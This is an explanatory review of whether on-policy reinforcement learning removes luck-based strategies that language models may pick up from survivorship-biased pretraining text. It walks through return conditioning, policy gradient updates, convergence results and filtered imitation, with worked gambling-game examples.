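# Whether on-policy reinforcement learning corrects luck-based strategies inherited from pretraining

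## What a luck-based strategy is and how a language model could learn one

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer program by scoring its actions and making those that led to higher scores more likely. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, usually apply reinforcement learning after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text, most of it written by people. A model that predicts such text well can also produce it, so after pretraining it has a range of approaches to tasks such as proving a theorem, fixing a program or pitching a company.

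Some of those ways may be bad but look good in writing, because people write at length about the founder who mortgaged the house and got rich, and much less about the founders who mortgaged theirs and lost it. A model that imitates successful people could therefore learn gambles that helped a few people and hurt everyone else. Reinforcement learning might remove these habits, since a gamble with poor average results should earn poor average rewards once the model tries it many times. Researchers hold views of reinforcement learning that imply different answers, and few studies test the question directly.

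### Policies, attempts and rewards

A policy gives the probability that a model will choose each possible action in a given situation, such as 70% for one action and 30% for another. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) applies this idea to language models in the usual way. The situation, or state, is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old text with that token added. An attempt, also called a rollout or a trajectory, is one complete run of the model at a task, from prompt to final reward. The reward is a number, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. When rewards arrive at several points in an attempt, their sum is the return.

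Expected reward is the average reward of a policy over all random outcomes. A policy that earns 10 half the time and loses 12 the other half has an expected reward of −1. Most reinforcement learning is designed to raise expected reward. Training is on-policy when it uses attempts made by the current version of the model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) defines off-policy training as learning about one policy from data that a different policy generated. Pretraining text is about as far off-policy as data can be, because other people took the actions, in circumstances the model never saw.

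A luck-based strategy is one that appears often among recorded successes although its average result is worse than that of an available alternative. A reliable strategy has a good average result when someone repeats it with new chance events each time, but it can still lose most of the time. For example, a bet that costs 1 and returns 1,000 one time in a hundred gains 9 on average, so by this definition it is reliable for anyone who can afford to keep placing it.

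Rewards vary from attempt to attempt for several reasons. Environment luck is variation from chance events outside the model's control, such as an opponent's dice, a market's movement or a customer's mood. Grader luck comes from a grader that accepts wrong work or rejects right work. The model also adds variation by drawing each token at random from its probabilities, so two attempts at the same prompt usually differ. The source of the variation matters because training can change the model's sampling, which is part of the policy, but can't change chance events in the environment.

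Writing text involves no environment luck because, as Russo notes in passing, adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. If the model solves an algebra problem and a sound program checks the answer, the same solution earns the same reward every time. Environment luck enters when the outcome also depends on uncertain events outside the text, such as whether a user replies or a stock rises. Luck-based strategies in the full sense are possible only in such cases.

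### Why successes crowd the written record

Survivorship bias arises when someone draws conclusions from the cases that survived a selection and overlooks those that did not. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the first description to the statistician Wald, who studied battle damage on military aircraft in 1943. Damage on a returning plane shows where a plane can be hit and keep flying. Planes hit elsewhere did not return, so no one could inspect them.

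Stories work in the same way. *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (2025) uses a test story about shipwrecked sailors who reported that dolphins had saved their lives by pushing them to an island. In the story, marine biologists later find that dolphins playfully push swimmers in every direction. The sailors whom the dolphins pushed out to sea did not survive to report it. The survivors' accounts are all accurate, but someone who read only those accounts would conclude that a drowning person should swim towards the dolphins.

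*The Gold in Bias* (2026) gives a business example in which researchers look for the causes of success among software start-ups but study only companies that are still in business. The data leave out many companies that had the same characteristics but failed, perhaps through bad timing or poor management. The researchers will therefore wrongly conclude that these characteristics caused the surviving companies' success.

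Leaving out failures is not enough, though, to make a bad strategy look better than a good one. Suppose 1,000 people try a bold plan and 100 succeed, while another 1,000 try a cautious plan and 600 succeed. If every success earns one article and no failure earns any, there will be six times as many articles about the cautious plan. A reader can't work out the success rates from these articles, but would still rank the cautious plan higher. That ranking could reverse if the bold plan were much more popular. If 10,000 people tried it at the same success rate, there would be 1,000 articles about it against 600 for the cautious plan. The ranking could also reverse if the bold plan's successes were more spectacular and attracted more writing. At twenty articles each, its original 100 successes would produce 2,000 articles against 600. Both situations seem fairly common in real life, and the second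 may be more worrying, because strategies with highly variable outcomes are the ones that produce spectacular successes.

### Outcome conditioning and the gambling example

The theory of how a learner goes wrong on such records comes mostly from research on game-playing and robot-control agents. Around 2021, several groups began training sequence models, the type of network behind language models, on stored records of play, each labelled with its return. The best known of these systems, the Decision Transformer, learns to predict the next action from the situation and the return that eventually followed. To use it, an operator specifies a high return and the model predicts the actions. Using a model trained on records to predict which action goes with a stated outcome is called outcome conditioning.

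Bayes' rule gives the answer that a perfectly trained model would return. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write it as

P(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

Here a is the action, s the situation and g the stated return. β is the policy of whoever produced the records, so β(a | s) is how often they took the action in that situation. P(g | s, a) is how often the return g followed when they did. The denominator is the same for every action and only makes the probabilities sum to one. An action therefore gets a higher probability the more often it was taken and the more often it led to exactly g. The formula leaves out what the action led to on all other occasions, including the losses when a gamble failed.

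*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates the harm of a luck-based strategy with a three-action game. Action a0 yields 5 half the time and −15 the other half, averaging −5. Action a1 yields 1 half the time and −6 the other half, averaging −2.5. Action a2 always yields 1, so the best policy is to take it every time. The records come from a player who chooses among the three actions uniformly at random, and they include every loss.

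Suppose an operator conditions the model on a reward of 1. Action a0 never yields 1, so it drops out. Actions a1 and a2 each account for a third of the records, but a1 yields 1 only half the time, while a2 always does. Of the records with a reward of 1, one third therefore come from a1 and two thirds from a2, and a model that has learned the records perfectly will choose the two actions in those proportions. Since a1 yields −2.5 on average, the model's average reward is −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3, or about −0.17, even though always choosing a2 would yield the requested 1 every time.

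More data won't help, because the figure of −0.17 already assumes unlimited records and a model with no prediction error. A larger model would only get closer to that figure.

Conditioning the model on a higher return makes its results worse. Only a0 ever yields 5, the highest return in the data, so a model conditioned on 5 takes a0 every time and averages −5.

| Return the operator asks for | Actions the model takes | Average result |
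|---|---|---|
| 5 | a0 always | −5.0 |
| 1 | a1 one third, a2 two thirds | −0.17 |
| −6 | a1 always | −2.5 |
| −15 | a0 always | −5.0 |

Requesting the best possible result produces the same behaviour as requesting the worst. The player who chose at random averaged about −2.17, which is better than the result of requesting 5.

A looser request would be for a gain of any size, which is perhaps closer to what text about success contains. By the same rule, a0 and a1 each supply a quarter of the winning records and a2 supplies half. Imitating all the winners then averages about −1.4, which is better than choosing at random but still a loss in a game that offers a sure gain.

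Selecting records by outcome also selects the coin flips. Among records that ended in 5, a0 won every time, which doesn't happen in any real environment. Russo writes that conditioning on success picks out both good actions and lucky draws from the environment, and that a policy that imitates the actions "cannot re-create the luck".

Paster and colleagues proved that outcome conditioning can reliably reproduce an outcome only if that outcome is independent of the environment's randomness. This means that learning that a record ended in the outcome must not change the probability of any chance event along the way, given the actions up to that point. In the gambling game, an outcome of 5 doesn't meet this condition, because learning that a record ended in 5 changes the probability for a0's coin from one half to certainty. The outcome "the player took a2" does meet it, because it gives no information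 about any coin. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a perfectly fitted model, as the example does.

Their remedy, ESPER, follows from the theorem. It sorts records into clusters and penalises any clustering that helps a second network predict the environment's chance events. It then labels each record with the average return of its cluster and trains the model to act on those averages. In the gambling game, a cluster could hold all the records with the same action. Wins and losses from a0 would then both be labelled −5, so asking the model for a high return would no longer make it choose a0.

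The experiments compared a Decision Transformer conditioned on returns, ESPER, and CQL (conservative Q-learning) on records from three games of chance. CQL estimates the average future return of each action and prefers actions with high estimates. The Connect Four opponent played partly at random, and 2048 is a number puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. The scores are the best that each method reached, on a scale where the best possible average is 1.

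| Task | Return conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

On the gambling task, CQL found the best policy from the same records that led the return-conditioned model astray, which puts the fault in the conditioning rather than in the data. That advantage did not carry over to Connect Four, where CQL did worse than the return-conditioned model, presumably because estimating averages, as CQL does, is hard in its own way. These results from 2022, with three training runs per figure, demonstrate a mechanism in small networks trained on game records, and the experiments did not test any language model.

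### When conditioning on outcomes works

Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that outcome conditioning succeeds under three conditions. First, the stated return must appear reasonably often in the records. Second, the environment must be nearly deterministic, so that the same action in the same situation nearly always has the same result. Third, the operator must consistently lower the stated return as rewards come in. For example, if the stated return is 10 and the model collects 4, the operator must lower it to 6.

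Under these conditions, the shortfall between the return requested and the average return achieved is at most ε(1/α + 2)H². Here ε is the chance that the environment departs from its usual behaviour at any step, α is the frequency of the requested return in the records, and H is the number of steps. If the environment involves no luck, ε is zero and so is the shortfall. If luck plays even a small part, the shortfall can be large when the requested return is rare, because ε is divided by α.

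One of their counterexamples shows that the problem can arise even in an almost deterministic environment. A safe action always gives a reward of 0.99, while a gamble gives 1 in 1% of cases and nothing in the other 99%. Both actions are equally common in the training data. Only the gamble can give a reward of 1, so a model conditioned on 1 always gambles and averages 0.01 when it could have had 0.99. Conditioning on 0.99 instead would have fixed the problem.

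In another of their examples, the closest of the set to the situation with text, changing the request doesn't help. A good action succeeds 99% of the time, but only 1% of people try it. Everyone else takes a poor action that succeeds 1% of the time. The two actions are equally common among the recorded successes, because the poor action's popularity exactly offsets its failure rate. A model that imitates the successes therefore picks each action half the time and succeeds half the time. This is an improvement on the population it learned from, which succeeds about 2% of the time, but always taking the good action would succeed 99% of the time.

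This second case suggests some caution about the size of the danger. Russo proves that when success is a yes-or-no outcome and is what one really wants, exact success conditioning (training by imitating only the successful attempts) never lowers the success rate. Harm can arise when "success" means passing a high bar on a sliding scale. He illustrates this with a hundred slot machines, of which ninety-nine have volatile payouts averaging 0.5 and one pays steadily around 0.9. Imitating the records above a moderately high bar picks out the steady machine and beats conditioning on a faithful yes-or-no version of the reward. With a still higher bar, most of the selected records come from the volatile machines, and the imitator eventually does worse than the random player who made the records. How far text misleads a model may therefore depend on which successes it describes. A model could learn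 decent strategies from accounts of people who did fairly well, but accounts of billionaires may mislead it more because they are selected by a very high bar.

### Knowledge the imitator doesn't have

A strategy that is reliable for one person can also be a gamble for anyone who copies it without knowing what that person knew. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) describe a game with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so the records show each box opened half the time and a prize found every time. A model trained on these records, without being told where the prize is, can only pick a box at random. It then predicts a prize with certainty, because whoever opened a box in its data found one, but the true chance is one half. The paper calls this mistake delusion. The model treats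 its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, although only the expert's choice was evidence of that.

Their remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, meaning choices that reveal nothing about hidden facts, and to learn only from their results. Their example has five slot machines, of which the best pays 75% of the time and the others 25%, and an expert who picks the best one 60% of the time. The naive imitator settles mostly on a bad machine in two of its three printed sample runs, because each choice raises the probability it assigns to an expert choosing that machine. With the correction, all three runs drift towards the best machine. Six short runs are too few to measure the size of the effect, but the mechanism follows from the probabilities.

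Ortega and colleagues extend the argument to goals and returns. The operator chooses the desired outcome, so conditioning on it gives the model false information about hidden facts, as if wanting the prize were evidence of where it is. They also apply the analysis to language models, because people write with intentions and knowledge that the text may not show. For example, an investor's memoir might describe the trades but omit the phone calls that informed them. They say the effect should be small when the observations reveal enough about the hidden facts, because conditioning and intervening then give nearly the same predictions. They expect this to be the case in many practical domains.

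### Whether language models really inherit such strategies

All of this makes it plausible that pretraining passes on luck-based strategies. It doesn't establish that it does so, or how often.

*Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) states the premise most directly, in the context of finance. It argues that if pretraining text disproportionately covers large, well-known firms that survived, a model's learned associations will reflect the experience of survivors, and the model may come to prefer such firms. This argument concerns what skewed text could do and doesn't include a measurement of how skewed any particular model's preferences are. A model could also prefer famous companies without adopting a losing strategy.

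*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* includes a test for survivorship bias, but it measures how a model reasons about a one-sided prompt. The model must judge how important a characteristic is for telling good entities from bad ones. One version of the prompt gives nearly equal figures for both groups, and the other gives figures for the good group only. A model that rates the characteristic as more important in the second version has given too much weight to the survivors. A model could pass or fail this test whether or not it had absorbed bad habits from its training text.

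There are decent reasons to doubt that a model would learn luck-based strategies from pretraining. Text contains many accounts of failure, such as bankruptcy reports, court records and forum posts from people who lost their savings. It also contains base rates, such as the share of new restaurants that close within a few years, and a great deal of expert analysis, including textbook warnings about survivorship bias. A model that has learned all this may well advise against mortgaging the house. Pretraining also doesn't filter text by success, so the model trains on text about people who went bankrupt as well as people who got rich.

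The gambling game weakens this objection but does not remove it. The game's records contained every loss, in exact proportion, and the conditioned model still gambled, because the request for a high return made it disregard the losses. A model's choice depends on whether it draws on the whole record or only on the part that fits a description of success. Asking for a brilliant investor's plan might have the same effect as requesting a high return, and so might later training that teaches a model to sound like an accomplished professional. A prompt that asks which plan works best on average might avoid this effect. Unlike the Decision Transformer, a language model can also use written statements about averages, an ability with no equivalent in the three-action game.

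So the premise rests largely on an analogy with return-conditioned agents. The analogy is loose in the most important respect, because game records include a number for the outcome and most text doesn't. Direct tests are hard to find. One could test the premise by giving a pretrained model decisions with known average results, asking it in one prompt for a successful person's choice and in another for a choice with no mention of success, and counting how often each prompt produces a losing gamble. A difference between the two counts would be evidence that the model conditions on outcomes. If losing gambles were common with both prompts, the more likely cause would be the text itself, where the poor strategy may be the popular one.

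## The view that reinforcement learning corrects luck by averaging over fresh attempts

If pretraining does pass on luck-based strategies, training on the model's own attempts seems like the natural remedy, because a strategy then has to succeed on average rather than once. Suppose the pretraining data includes memoirs by founders who mortgaged their houses and succeeded. A model that does the same in a thousand simulated start-ups will mostly go bankrupt, and each bankruptcy will make it a little less likely to try again. On the optimistic view, this happens to any strategy that owed its reputation to luck.

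### From average reward to an update rule

The policy gradient is the direction of parameter change that raises expected reward fastest, and Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it in a few steps. Write θ for the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), τ for one complete attempt, R(τ) for its total reward and p(τ) for the probability that an attempt goes exactly that way. Expected reward J is a sum over all possible attempts:

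J(θ) = Σ p(τ) × R(τ)

The probability of an attempt is a product of three kinds of terms: the chance of the starting situation s₀, the policy's probability π(aₜ | sₜ) of each action, and the environment's probability P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) of each new situation:

p(τ) = P(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × …

The symbol ∇ stands for the rate of change with respect to each parameter. Changing θ changes how likely an attempt is but not what it earns, so ∇J = Σ ∇p(τ) × R(τ). No one can sum over every possible attempt. A rule from calculus, ∇p = p × ∇log p, turns the sum into an average, which a trainer can estimate by running some attempts:

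∇J = average of R(τ) × ∇log p(τ)

The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The terms for the starting situation and the environment don't depend on θ, so their rates of change are zero and only the policy's terms remain:

∇J = average of R(τ) × Σ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)

REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, runs a batch of attempts, makes the actions in each attempt more likely in proportion to that attempt's reward, and repeats this with the updated model. To make an action more likely, it moves the model's parameters along the gradient ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ).

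The environment's probabilities no longer appear in the formula, but its luck still affects the average. The trainer doesn't need to know the odds, because random outcomes occur in the attempts in roughly the right proportions. A gamble that wins 1% of the time will win in about 1% of the attempts that include it, and the losses in the other 99% also count toward the average.

In this raw form the estimate is noisy. If all rewards are positive, every attempt raises the probability of its own actions, and good actions gain on bad ones only because larger rewards raise it more. Trainers therefore subtract a baseline, a number that may depend on the situation but not on the action. The subtraction doesn't change the gradient on average, because a policy's probabilities always sum to one and the baseline's effects cancel. The usual baseline is the average reward from that situation. The difference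 estimates the advantage, which is how much better the action did than the policy's average. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative one become less likely.

REINFORCE leave-one-out, a common method for training language models, runs several attempts at one prompt. It estimates each attempt's advantage as its reward minus a baseline, the average reward of the other attempts. If four attempts earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the successful attempt has an estimated advantage of 1 and each failure has −1/3. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, describe this estimate as unbiased, meaning it is correct on average.

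Jang (2026) shows in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* that when the only reward arrives at the end, REINFORCE gives the same update whether one treats a language model's whole answer as a single action or each token as a separate one. To that extent, training a model on answers that may contain thousands of tokens is like a game with a single choice, such as which slot machine to play.

### The gambling example under training

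In the gambling game of Paster and colleagues, action a0 averages −5, a1 averages −2.5 and a2 always yields 1. A policy that chooses uniformly at random averages −2.17. The advantages under that policy are:

- a0: −5 + 2.17 = −2.83
- a1: −2.5 + 2.17 = −0.33
- a2: 1 + 2.17 = 3.17

When a0 wins 5 in a single attempt, the result is 7.17 above average, and the update makes that gamble more likely. When it loses 15, the result is 12.83 below average. The two outcomes are equally common, so these differences average to −2.83. Training therefore reinforces lucky wins and relies on the losses to outweigh them.

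Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, study a simple policy that suits this game. Each action has a score θ(a), and the policy turns scores into probabilities with the softmax rule, π(a) = exp θ(a) / Σ exp θ. The policy gradient then gives this update, where η is the learning rate (the size of the step) and A(a) is the advantage:

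new θ(a) = old θ(a) + η × π(a) × A(a)

With all scores starting at zero and η at 0.5, the first update raises the score of a2 by 0.5 × 1/3 × 3.17, or 0.53, and lowers the scores of a1 by 0.06 and a0 by 0.47. The figures below come from recomputing the probabilities and advantages after each update. They use exact averages, as if every update drew on unlimited attempts.

| Updates | a0 | a1 | a2 | Average reward |
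|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | −2.17 |
| 1 | 19.1% | 29.0% | 51.9% | −1.16 |
| 2 | 10.3% | 18.6% | 71.0% | −0.27 |
| 3 | 6.0% | 11.2% | 82.8% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 3.0% | 5.6% | 91.5% | 0.63 |
| 10 | 1.3% | 2.3% | 96.4% | 0.84 |

When the operator asked for a return of 5, return conditioning led the imitator to choose a0 every time. Here the operator doesn't ask for a specific return, and the probability of choosing either gamble gradually falls.

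A uniform start is easier than the case at issue, in which the model already prefers the gamble. If the model instead begins with 90% on a0 and 5% on each of the others, the same updates still work, raising a2 to 51% after five updates and 94% after ten. But a1 also rises at first, from 5% to 15% after five updates, before falling to 3% by the tenth. The model's average starts at about −4.6, so a1, which averages −2.5, initially has a positive advantage. If training stopped after five updates, the model would be using a losing gamble three times as often as at the start. Each update compares an action with what the model currently does, so a bad strategy can become more common as long as the model's other habits are worse.

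### Why it matters that the model chooses the action

Records can reflect knowledge that the imitator lacks, as in the two-box game of Ortega and colleagues. Suppose a trade pays off 90% of the time for traders with a good tip and 20% of the time for everyone else. If traders make it only after a good tip, the trade will have a 90% success rate in the records, but a model that copies it without the tip will succeed 20% of the time.

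During reinforcement learning, the model draws the action from its own probabilities, which depend only on the text it is given. The model never received the tip, so the tip can't influence its choice. Its success rate will therefore approach 20%, the true figure for a trader in its position. Medical researchers assign treatments at random for much the same reason. If doctors chose, healthier patients might get one treatment more often, and the comparison would reflect differences in health as well as the effects of the treatments. In the two-box game, a model that opened boxes itself would find the prize half the time, which would correct its belief that any box it opens must hold the prize.

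This removes the effect of hidden knowledge. New attempts also deal with luck, a separate problem, because the environment draws its chance events again each time, regardless of how the attempt will end. The model's own attempts therefore include the losses that a selection of successful records leaves out, and they occur at their true frequency as long as the trainer keeps them.

The argument also applies to strategies that seem worse than they are. If mainly desperate companies try a certain kind of restructuring, the records will link it to failure even if it helps. A model could discover the restructuring's real value, but only if it tries it on ordinary companies.

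Training is rarely strictly on-policy. According to Lambert, trainers commonly take one to four update steps on each batch of attempts, so a slightly older version of the model chose the actions used in the later steps. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used policy gradient algorithm, accounts for this by weighting each action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. The causal argument still holds, because the older version had no hidden knowledge either and the trainer has a record of the exact probabilities with which it chose its actions, whereas no such probabilities exist for the people who wrote the pretraining text.

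### What mathematicians have proved

The gambling table shows one game going well. Mei and colleagues prove that the same update always reaches the best policy in any game with a single choice among a fixed number of actions, if the trainer uses exact gradients and every action starts with some probability. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a learning rate of 2/5 and a single best action, the shortfall from the best average reward after t updates is at most

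1 / (c² × t)

where c is the lowest probability that the best action ever has during training. From a uniform start over K actions, the bound is 5K²/t. For three actions that is 45/t, so 450 updates guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1. Real progress can be much faster than the bound, as in the table, although the table also used a larger learning rate than the theorem allows.

The constant c depends on the starting policy and can be large. In one of their examples, three actions give rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the model starts with 94% probability on the worst. If the best action starts with 5% and the second best with 1%, 100 updates bring the model close to the best policy. If those two figures are swapped, the model first moves towards the second-best action and needs more than 7,000 updates to get away from it. The same mechanism raised the probability of a1 in the gambling game,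 but it is far slower here because the gap between 1.0 and 0.9 is small. A familiar strategy that is nearly as good as the best one may therefore survive a great deal of training, even with perfect information about average rewards, although the model loses little reward during the delay.

They extend the result to tasks with many situations, provided training has some probability of starting in each one. Without this condition, the result can fail. In one counterexample, each situation is a separate game that leads only back to itself. If training leaves out one of these games, the gradient there is zero and the model's behaviour in that game never changes. An inherited gamble could persist in the same way if the training tasks never include the kind of decision it affects.

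Results that rely on exact gradients don't show that training corrects luck, because they assume the trainer already knows every action's true average payout. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2024) later dropped this assumption for games with a single choice in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, where the model samples one action at a time and learns from its random payout. They prove that the model still converges to the best policy, with a shortfall that shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t attempts. One reason is that the updates never reduce an action's probability faster than about 1/t. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the model tries every action infinitely often, so a run of bad luck can't permanently eliminate a good one.

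*Small steps no more* (2025) extends the convergence result to any constant learning rate, proving that the policy converges with probability 1 as the number of updates goes to infinity. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result to policies in which actions share parameters, under certain conditions on how they share them. This is a step towards neural networks, where changing one behaviour usually alters others, but a language model is far more complicated than a linear policy.

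For games of chance, then, the optimistic view has proofs behind it as well as intuition. To apply them to a language model, one has to assume that:

- the model gives the reliable strategy enough probability to try it. Softmax never assigns exactly zero, so a language model meets the formal condition, but a strategy that needs ten choices of 1% each has a probability of one in 10²⁰.
- training continues for long enough. The guarantees with random payouts concern the long run, and a real training run stops.
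- the updates follow the gradient of average reward, and not of some modified quantity that is easier to compute.
- the update can separate the actions that mattered from the others in the same attempt. In a game with one choice this is trivial.
- the reward is correct, so that a bad answer doesn't earn a good mark.
- the chance events in training have the same odds as those the model will meet in use. Averaging over a thousand simulated markets that always recover would teach the model to buy every dip.

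### The "era of experience"

David Silver and Richard Sutton make the best-known recent case for learning from one's own attempts in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at Go, and Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. They argue that imitation can make a system competent at many things but probably can't make it superhuman in important fields, and that future agents will learn mostly from interacting with their environments.

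They argue that an agent trained to imitate human reasoning may inherit "flawed assumptions or inherent biases" from the data. In their example, an agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem through spirits, while one trained on thought from 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People moved past both ways of thinking by running experiments and observing the results. An agent that acts in the world can likewise "test its inherited assumptions against reality", while one that can't will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". They also want agents to predict the causal effects of their own actions and plan with those predictions. Their examples are outdated theories rather than lucky gambles, but the belief that mortgaging the house leads to riches is also an assumption that experience could overturn.

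Silver and Sutton place equal weight on where the reward comes from. In much current training, a person, or a model of that person's preferences, judges an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton prefer grounded rewards, which measure what happened afterwards, such as exam results, profit or a patient's resting heart rate. The difference could be important for luck-based strategies, because a rater who has read the same success stories as the model may approve the same gambles, and training would then reinforce them even without a lucky outcome. Measured profit doesn't depend on the rater's beliefs, but it depends on chance much more than a rater's opinion does, so grounded rewards would remove one source of error and increase the need for averaging.

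Silver and Sutton's evidence for this view is uneven. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system, started with about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. This is impressive evidence that a system can go well beyond its examples, but a formal proof checker involves no environment luck. Backgammon and poker, which they also cite, are better evidence. Dice or cards can decide a single game, yet programs that learned through self-play matched or beat strong human players. However, those programs could play enormous numbers of games in a simulator with exact rules. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that such agents did not progress from simulation to open-ended real-world problems, and that physical experience, such as a drug trial, takes time.

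Silver made the case again at the 12th Heidelberg Laureate Forum, where, according to Physics World, he argued that giving a system existing human knowledge avoids the field's most important problem, which is how a machine can work out solutions on its own. He has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, with a reported seed round of about $1 billion, according to the blog post *Learning from experience* (2026). The funding suggests that investors are confident, but it isn't evidence that the argument is right.

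The narrower claim, that reinforcement learning gives a language model the causal knowledge that imitation lacks, is much harder to find. Silver and Sutton come close, but their essay is largely a forecast. *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment*, a critical reply on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, takes them to mean future advances in which reinforcement learning is far more central than in reasoning models like OpenAI's o3. Silver and Sutton also write that training on human preferences bypassed core ideas of reinforcement learning, including exploration and the estimation of future rewards. Their optimism therefore applies more clearly to agents that act over long periods and learn from measured consequences than to a language model that receives one score at the end of each answer.

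## The view that sparse-reward reinforcement learning is imitation of rare successes

When a language model receives a single score of 0 or 1 at the end of each answer, the REINFORCE update makes the model more likely to repeat an answer that scored 1 and changes nothing after an answer that scored 0. If the reward is also sparse, meaning that few answers score 1, almost everything the model writes has no effect on training, and it learns by copying its rare successes.

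This description casts doubt on the view that on-policy reinforcement learning corrects luck-based strategies. A model could have picked up these strategies in pretraining by imitating successful people, and reinforcement learning now seems to repeat the mistake with the model's own successes. A simulated founder who mortgages the house and gets rich earns a reward of 1, so the mortgage becomes more likely. The simulated founders who go bankrupt earn 0 and have no effect on the model. One might conclude that sparse-reward training accounts for luck no better than reading only success stories would.

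The description is correct, and several papers prove versions of it. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because a strategy's share of the successes depends on both how often the model tries it and how often it works.

### Filtered imitation as a training method

Language model developers often use success conditioning, or filtered imitation, under the name rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They have the model write several answers to each prompt, discard those that a grader scores poorly, and continue ordinary next-token training on the rest. Russo describes this as a core part of post-training and gives Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 as examples. STaR (Zelikman et al., 2022) fine-tunes a model on its own written reasoning whenever that reasoning led to the correct answer.

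Filtered imitation is mathematically close to reinforcement learning, though developers can treat it as an alternative. Kim and Barke (2026), in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, describe STaR and a similar method, ReST-EM, as alternatives. Eysenbach and colleagues did some of the early work on the mathematical connection in *Imitating past successes can be very suboptimal* (2022). Russo credits them with writing down the policy that filtered imitation produces and noting that it improves on the original policy when there is a single goal, but says they did not analyse how the method fails.

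### Why the first step of imitation is a policy gradient step

Lemma 5.1 in Russo's paper gives the exact relationship, and the proof is short. Write J for the success rate, which is the same as expected reward when every reward is 0 or 1. Suppose the model makes a very large number of attempts and a filter keeps the successes. An attempt τ occurs with probability p(τ) and passes the filter only if its reward R(τ) is 1. Its share of the successes is therefore

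p(τ) × R(τ) / J

where dividing by J makes the shares sum to one. Imitation raises the average log-probability of the actions in these successes, so its first step follows the gradient

Σ [p(τ) × R(τ) / J] × Σ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The outer sum runs over attempts and the inner one over the steps of each attempt. Since J is the same for every attempt, it can move to the front. What remains is an average over all attempts, including the failures, which count as zero:

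(1/J) × average of R(τ) × Σ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) = ∇J / J

The average on the left is the policy gradient formula. The first step of imitating successes therefore points in the direction that raises the success rate fastest, and differs from a REINFORCE step only in length. At a success rate of 1%, the imitation step is a hundred times longer for the same learning rate, but a smaller learning rate removes that difference.

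The proof makes no assumption about the environment, so it also holds for tasks with dice or markets, but it requires the attempts to come from the current model. After the first training step the model has changed, while the stored successes still come from the older version. Russo describes training as two nested loops. The outer loop collects and filters new attempts, and the inner loop takes one or more imitation steps on them. The procedure is REINFORCE if the inner loop takes only one step. If it takes many, the later steps pull the model towards a fixed target, which is how the older model behaved when it succeeded. Developers have a reason to take many steps, because generating and grading new attempts often costs far more than training again on existing ones.

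In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove a matching result for tasks with a single choice, which can be a whole answer. Their version allows any non-negative reward. A policy gradient step then moves the model towards imitating its own answers, each weighted by its reward, so an answer that earns half marks counts as half an example.

Kim and Barke show that the relationship holds in every batch, not just on average. If K of N attempts succeed, the REINFORCE update equals K/N times the imitation update. If none succeed, REINFORCE makes no change and there is nothing to imitate. Such batches are often seen when rewards are sparse. At a success rate of one in 10,000, about 98.7% of batches of 128 attempts contain no success.

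The extra factor of 1/J matters more when training covers several problems. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 1%. REINFORCE adds the two policy gradients with equal weight. If the imitator averages the successes within each problem and then gives the problems equal weight, it multiplies the first gradient by 2 and the second by 100. The harder problem gains fifty times as much relative weight, and the combined update can point in a different direction, as Kim and Barke note. Pooling all the successes removes the difference, because the pool contains fifty successes on the easier problem for each one on the harder problem.

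Weighting problems equally could be risky when successes come from luck. If a model succeeds on a problem 1% of the time by chance, its few successes are weak evidence about which actions were good. Equal weighting would give them as much influence as the many successes on a problem where the model's choices mattered.

### What failures contribute

Most current reinforcement learning methods subtract a baseline, so they also learn from failures, which an imitator never sees. On average, though, these failures push the policy in the same direction as the successes do.

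To see why, let g be the policy gradient for one problem. Over all of the model's attempts, ∇log π averages to zero, because a policy can't make some actions more likely without making others less likely. The successes average g/J, by the lemma. The failures make up the remaining 1 − J of the attempts, so they must average −g/(1 − J) for the total to be zero. With a baseline b, successes have a score of 1 − b and failures a score of −b, and the expected update is

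J × (1 − b) × g/J + (1 − J) × (−b) × (−g/(1 − J)) = (1 − b)g + bg = g

The baseline b only changes how much of the update comes from successes and how much from failures. The whole update comes from successes when b is 0 and from failures when b is 1, so a trainer who set b to 1 and discarded every success would still move the model in the same direction on average.

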